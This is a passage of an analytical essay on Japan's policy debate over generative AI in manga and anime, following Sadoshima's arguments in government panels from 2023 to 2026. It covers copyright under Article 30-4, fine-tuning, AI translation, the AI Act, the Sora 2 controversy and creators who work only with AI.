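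Several members doubted parts of this. Naoaki Okazaki, a specialist in language technology, warned that vague limits on Article 30-4 would make developers more secretive, because disclosing their data would give opponents material for a claim. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor, thought contracts could work even where training was free by law. Collecting and cleaning data costs a lot, so a developer may gladly pay a publisher for a complete set in a convenient format. When the chair asked Sadoshima for his opinion, he said he had nothing to add. The draft dealt with fine-tuning and how creators could earn money from AI, the two subjects he had pressed hardest in the autumn, so he may have been content with it, but he did not say so.

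The group's interim report, in May 2024, kept the combination of law, technology and contracts and left Article 30-4 unchanged. This was closer to Sadoshima's position than to the newspapers', but it is difficult to credit him with the result, because Okazaki and the law professor Yoshiyuki Tamura had defended Article 30-4 at the first meeting, while Sadoshima had never discussed its wording.

The government returned to the question of disclosure around January 2026, when it sought public comment on a draft code on AI, intellectual property and transparency. The code was voluntary and asked developers either to follow its principles or to explain why they did not. JASRAC had asked for a legal duty to disclose training material in October 2023.

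## The case for AI in Japan's manga and anime industry, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, while the study group was finishing its report on copyright, Sadoshima told the Government of Japan magazine why he was hopeful about AI. The internal combustion engine came from abroad, he said, but Toyota succeeded worldwide by using it to build better cars. He thought Japan could do the same with AI by fine-tuning it to do subtle things well. For manga, this would mean letting American and Chinese companies spend heavily on general models, then teaching those models what a good manga editor knows, such as how to pace a scene across a page.

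The comparison is imperfect because Toyota makes its own engines, while a studio that fine-tunes an American company's model usually depends on that company, which can raise the price or release its own manga tool. Open models, which anyone can download and keep, reduce this risk. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, later described much the same opportunity as Sadoshima. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes for a meeting in November 2025, he said that size mattered less now that developers could build new models out of existing ones, and that later training was essential for giving a model Japanese culture and values. His company would benefit if the government agreed.

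### Translation and feeling

Sadoshima expected AI translation to "break down language barriers". Artists could sell more of their work overseas, and foreign fans could read new chapters without delay. This is attractive for Cork, which sells rights abroad. AI translation would presumably help most with titles that sell too few copies in another language to pay for a human translator.

Publishers were already using AI in some of their editorial work by December 2026, when MANGA Watch's *「だってばよ」はどう訳す？* (2026) covered a session on the subject at the industry conference IMART. The headline, "How do you translate 'dattebayo'?", refers to the phrase with which the ninja Naruto ends his sentences. The phrase adds almost no meaning but immediately identifies him to Japanese readers. A machine can translate every sentence accurately and still lose the character's voice, so someone has to choose an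 equivalent and use it consistently for dozens of volumes. The session also covered ways to stop AI systems from learning from the manga they process, which matters to publishers submitting unpublished chapters.

He was more doubtful about stories. He said AI could invent the setting for a science-fiction manga and that talking to it was a good way to improve a work in any genre, but that it could not understand the subtle "waves" in human emotions. That was before OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024. AI systems have become much better writers since, so his assessment is a poor guide to what they can do now.

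In December 2025 Jun Rekimoto's laboratory announced a method for making manga, called "Panel-by-Panel Souls", in the University of Tokyo's *AI as a Partner for "Expression" rather than "Efficiency"*. The researchers said that image generators were bad at the slight facial expressions that manga depends on. Even a model that correctly identifies a character's hidden disappointment may draw an ordinary frown. The researchers had manga authors act out each expression with their own faces, and the system used the performance to control the drawing. The author decides what the character feels and the system draws it, which is close to how Sadoshima thinks professionals should use AI.

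Yasui and Oki, two students at Doshisha University, report in *デジタル化に伴う漫画業界の変化* that an adult manga generated entirely by AI has been a commercial success. Its sales don't show whether AI understands feelings, since people buy manga for many other reasons.

### Were professionals using it?

In May 2024 an unnamed member told Japan's AI Strategy Council that AI had hardly entered creative work. The Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) records the member as saying that AI was fine for amateurs, but that creators would not use generative AI for some time. The member said creators were anxious and their views spread widely, so the government needed to explain to them both the new possibilities and how it would protect their rights.

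Sadoshima is the most likely speaker because of the subject, but this time the comments don't follow the order of the attendance list. The remark is also somewhat at odds with his October 2023 account of professionals already using AI. He may have been disappointed by the results, or someone else may have been speaking.

Some manga professionals had started using generative AI by 2023, though most artists had not. Takahiro Ozawa, who writes for the two-person manga team Ume, began using the image generator Midjourney in his work in 2022 and built prompts for developing stories with ChatGPT in 2023, as he explained in *漫画制作における生成AI活用の現状* (2024), a talk at a government research institute. In 2023 Shinchosha published Rootport's *Cyberpunk: Peach John*, which the Government of Japan magazine called the first full-colour comic drawn with an image generator.

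### The argument of 2 June 2025

The fullest statement of the case for AI came at the council's meeting on 2 June 2025, five days after parliament passed the AI Act. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) again omits the speakers' names, but the order of the comments helps identify them. After the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, the attendance list names the lawyer Atsushi Okada, the engineering professor Yoshihiro Kawahara, Sadoshima, and Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies online information. The comments appear to follow the same order, moving from a lawyer's view of the Act to research, entertainment, and then deepfakes and elections, which suggests that Sadoshima made the comments on entertainment. The speaker on deepfakes also predicted that AI would start using AI and that society would change exponentially, a prediction Yamaguchi made under his own name three months later.

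The comments on entertainment therefore appear exactly where Sadoshima's should, and the speaker claimed to have a professional's feel for the work. Attributing them to Sadoshima is still an inference, but a much safer one than the attribution for May 2024.

Sadoshima began with labour, saying that Japanese entertainment was about to become a large export industry but had too few workers, who worked too many hours. He saw AI as the key to solving this problem. He said many creators rejected AI because they did not understand it, and that they needed to learn that it could greatly expand the industry, even though it still did some harm.

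He gave two other reasons why professionals held back. Copyright rules had not caught up with the technology, which made creators uneasy. Developers had also not fine-tuned their models well enough on the detailed craft of manga and anime, and creators did not want to accept lower quality for the sake of efficiency. Neither reason is a misunderstanding of AI, because an artist who has tried a tool may find that it draws hands badly and be unable to tell whether its output is safe to publish.

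Other countries were adopting AI faster than Japan. Sadoshima thought Koreans were so willing to use it because companies make their webtoons, the comics that readers scroll through on their phones, whereas individuals make manga. Chinese and American firms were rapidly training models on Japanese manga and anime, while Japan held back out of consideration for its creators. If nothing changed, foreign tools with unclear rights might take over the market.

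He is probably right about the webtoon companies, but financial incentives can explain the difference without ignorance. A studio that owns a comic can decide to use AI and keep the savings. A manga artist's living depends on a personal style that copyright does not protect, so she has more to lose if the same tools make that style cheap to copy.

Sadoshima wanted guidelines on rights that would let the people making manga and anime fine-tune models themselves, and a better shared supply of training data. He wanted the economy and education ministries to work on both together, and creators to be "enlightened". Summing up at the end of the meeting, Matsuo described the guidelines as "strict" rules on rights. Sadoshima had not asked for strict rules, and rules strict enough to satisfy the worried creators might well prevent some of the training he wanted.

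### Who gains from faster work?

The industry does have a labour shortage. The Straits Times reported in January 2026 that anime and manga had relied for decades on people working long hours at the minimum wage, sometimes as "apprentices", while streaming services kept raising demand. AI tools can also save a lot of work. Daichi Hiruma, who developed the manga tool Mazin Studio in a state-backed programme, says in *文章をマンガに自動変換するAIサービスの開発* that it cuts the work to between 40 and 70% of what drawing by hand takes, for the same quality. The user supplies rough sketches and character designs, then improves the pictures step by step with an image generator. Hiruma is describing his own product, but the saving he claims is smaller than the one Sadoshima spoke of in 2023, when he talked of doing a month's work in a week.

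But AI may not shorten working hours in an industry that is short of people partly because it pays them badly. If a chapter takes half the time, a magazine can ask for twice the pages or colour throughout, and a studio can hire half the assistants. Sadoshima did not say who should keep the time saved. An established artist with a good agent could probably insist on keeping some of it. Assistants, who do much of the work that AI would take over, have much less bargaining power.

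### Free training for everyone

Sadoshima thought the freedom to train AI under Article 30-4 was very important for progress in the field, but he admitted that foreign companies can use the same freedom, which was a difficulty for his argument. He responded that Japanese start-ups and large companies also needed a way to train on Japanese content, which he called urgent and as important as exporting that content.

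This would not give Japan much of an advantage by itself. If everyone may learn from the same published manga, the company with the most money and computers will usually learn the most. Charging for training would not obviously help either, because a start-up in Tokyo would find the fees much harder to afford than OpenAI would.

Japanese companies might do better with unpublished material. Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet told a government meeting in April 2026 that AI developers had collected nearly everything on the web, so unpublished data from Japanese factories and logistics was valuable worldwide. Manga publishers have similar material in decades of rough storyboards, rejected drafts and editors' corrections, which record how weak chapters became good ones. No foreign company can take these from a website. If the artists agreed, a publisher or agency could license them to a developer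 on its own terms. Sadoshima's proposal for shared data makes much more sense for this material than for finished volumes.

### The AI Act and the expert panel

The AI Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It set up a government headquarters for AI strategy and called for a national plan and guidelines for people who develop or use AI. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the companies involved, but it cannot fine them under the Act. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said the aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

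At the June meeting, the member who was probably Okada had argued that the lack of penalties could be a strength. He said that officials are often reluctant to punish companies when the law is unclear, but that they can raise a problem early if their only powers are to investigate and advise. This approach may work with Japanese companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but a foreign company that has trained on manga has little to fear from it.

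Since September 2025 Sadoshima has been one of sixteen members of the expert panel on AI strategy. The official membership list includes many professors, lawyers and technology executives, and he is again the only head of a creator agency. The panel's minutes name the speakers, so his views are easier to follow from then on.

At the first meeting, on 19 September, he said that Japan's culture of fan-made comics could produce the best AI creators in the world. But established creators feared infringement, and new AI creators kept their work to themselves for fear of criticism. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, he called for developers to disclose their training data and for a system to pay rights holders. He wanted a body like JASRAC, the music royalty society, to handle copyright for training, generation and distribution in one place. He also thought Japan could compete by building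 small models for particular industries and cultures, if there were clear rules and support for start-ups.

This is a considerable change from October 2023, when he told JASRAC he had doubts about sharing AI revenue. He has not explained the change, but JASRAC's reply may have persuaded him.

Radio stations and concert halls pay JASRAC because they cannot legally use the music otherwise. A developer who may train for free has much less reason to pay the manga society Sadoshima proposed, and he had called free training very important three months earlier. These positions are consistent only if the society mainly licenses uses that Article 30-4 does not cover, such as fine-tuning a model to reproduce one artist's expression, or sells data that developers cannot get elsewhere.

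### Sora 2

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 eleven days after that meeting, and users soon made clips of famous anime characters. The company at first expected rights holders to opt out if they objected. In late October CODA, an anti-piracy association of Japanese publishers and studios, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. On 31 October Kodansha and other large publishers issued a joint statement with the Japan Cartoonists Association and the Association of Japanese Animations. They wanted AI companies to ask before using a work, to be open about their training data and to pay the owners who agreed.

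The expert panel met again four days later. Sadoshima said he was worried about the many apparent infringements, but complained that Japanese publishers, film companies and game companies had only raised the issue while American AI companies were shaping the rules through lawsuits and other means. He argued that the two sides thought too differently for private companies to close the gap in time, and that the state had to decide how to deal with American and Chinese AI content. The minutes don't record him naming Sora 2, but he probably had the publishers' statement in mind.

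He was a little hard on the publishers, who had at least agreed on a common position within a month. But he was right that a statement does not bind OpenAI. A Japanese publisher can sue, but that takes years, and the model may no longer be in use by the time a court rules.

The AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said at the end of the meeting that copyright did seem to be a problem the private sector could not handle alone. At the same meeting, the economy ministry said it was supporting start-ups that build models for fields where Japan is strong, such as anime. Sadoshima had asked for such help in June, though the ministry did not credit him with the idea.

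### Do the objectors misunderstand AI?

Sadoshima's claim that creators resist AI because they don't understand it looks weak given the joint statement, whose signatories knew how opting out worked and disliked it. They may lose the legal argument, because their demand for permission before training goes further than Article 30-4. But better explanations of the technology would not change their minds. Sadoshima himself had proposed much of what they wanted in September, including disclosure and payment.

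The same applies to some objections from individual artists. *AI speeds up the creation of new manga art but threatens creativity* (Rosman, 2025) reports that traditional artists think AI lacks the "soul" and cultural nuance of manga. Sadoshima had said something similar about emotion less than a year earlier. This is a judgement about quality, which artists are entitled to make about their own work, even if it may be out of date.

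Members of the public are worried too. In November 2025 the government received 603 comments on its draft AI plan and 352 on its draft guidelines. Onoda said the comments on the guidelines were mainly about false information and protecting intellectual property. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, took them as a sign of strong concern about rights and safety, according to the minutes for 5 December. People who answer a consultation in a single week are not a representative sample, so the numbers don't show how many artists object.

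Some evidence supports Sadoshima. Yamaguchi told the panel in April 2026 that a survey of AI literacy had found especially poor understanding of copyright and of bias in AI. The survey was not specifically of manga artists, however, and people who misunderstand copyright may think the law is either stricter or looser than it is. Tanaka, or somebody with his interests, had warned the council in May 2024 that some people thought copying was acceptable if an AI did it. Those people needed explanations at least as much as the artists did.

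### Creators who use only AI

Sadoshima is not on the attendance list for the December meeting, where the panel left the final wording of the plan to its chair. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. When he next spoke, on 9 April 2026, he turned to people who make their work entirely with AI. According to the minutes, he said such creators were growing quickly on social media abroad, while those in Japan risked attack whenever they published. He said the government would need to think about their rights and freedom to work, as well as protecting existing creators.

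This is a broader version of his concern for teenage creators in 2023. The state can help by clarifying what is lawful, so that honest creators can answer accusations, but it can't make readers like AI manga or stop them from criticizing it. The word "rights" is also difficult here, because Japanese copyright protects a picture only if a person contributed creatively to it. Someone who types a short prompt and publishes the result may hold no copyright in it.

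Established artists feel the hostility as well. Inio Asano, the creator of *Goodnight Punpun*, cited the manga scene's attitude to AI as one reason for putting a series on hiatus, according to Automaton's *Goodnight Punpun creator Inio Asano says the manga scene's attitude towards AI*. Yasui and Oki found that publishers were unsure about AI creators and were mostly waiting for a large company to succeed with them first. Some did not mind who made a manga if it sold, but they were uncomfortable with AI works making money while artists who had struggled over theirs did not.

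Sadoshima also said in April that foreign platforms took much of the revenue from Japanese manga and video and nearly all the profit, leaving little for creators. He warned that the same would happen with AI creators unless Japan found a way to keep some of the income, and that the best of them would leave for foreign companies. This is a familiar complaint from him, but he did not say how Japan should keep the income.

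Okada gave the panel a more specific proposal at the same meeting. He said that creators also needed generative AI, and that treating the issue as a fight between copyright owners and AI companies could hollow out both industries. He wanted the government to use its investigative powers under the AI Act against the worst infringers and make it easier for willing owners to license their work and get paid. That would meet part of what Sadoshima had been asking for since June 2025, but it would do little about talent going abroad. Sadoshima said this problem was separate from protecting copyright or developing AI, and that somebody still had to address it.
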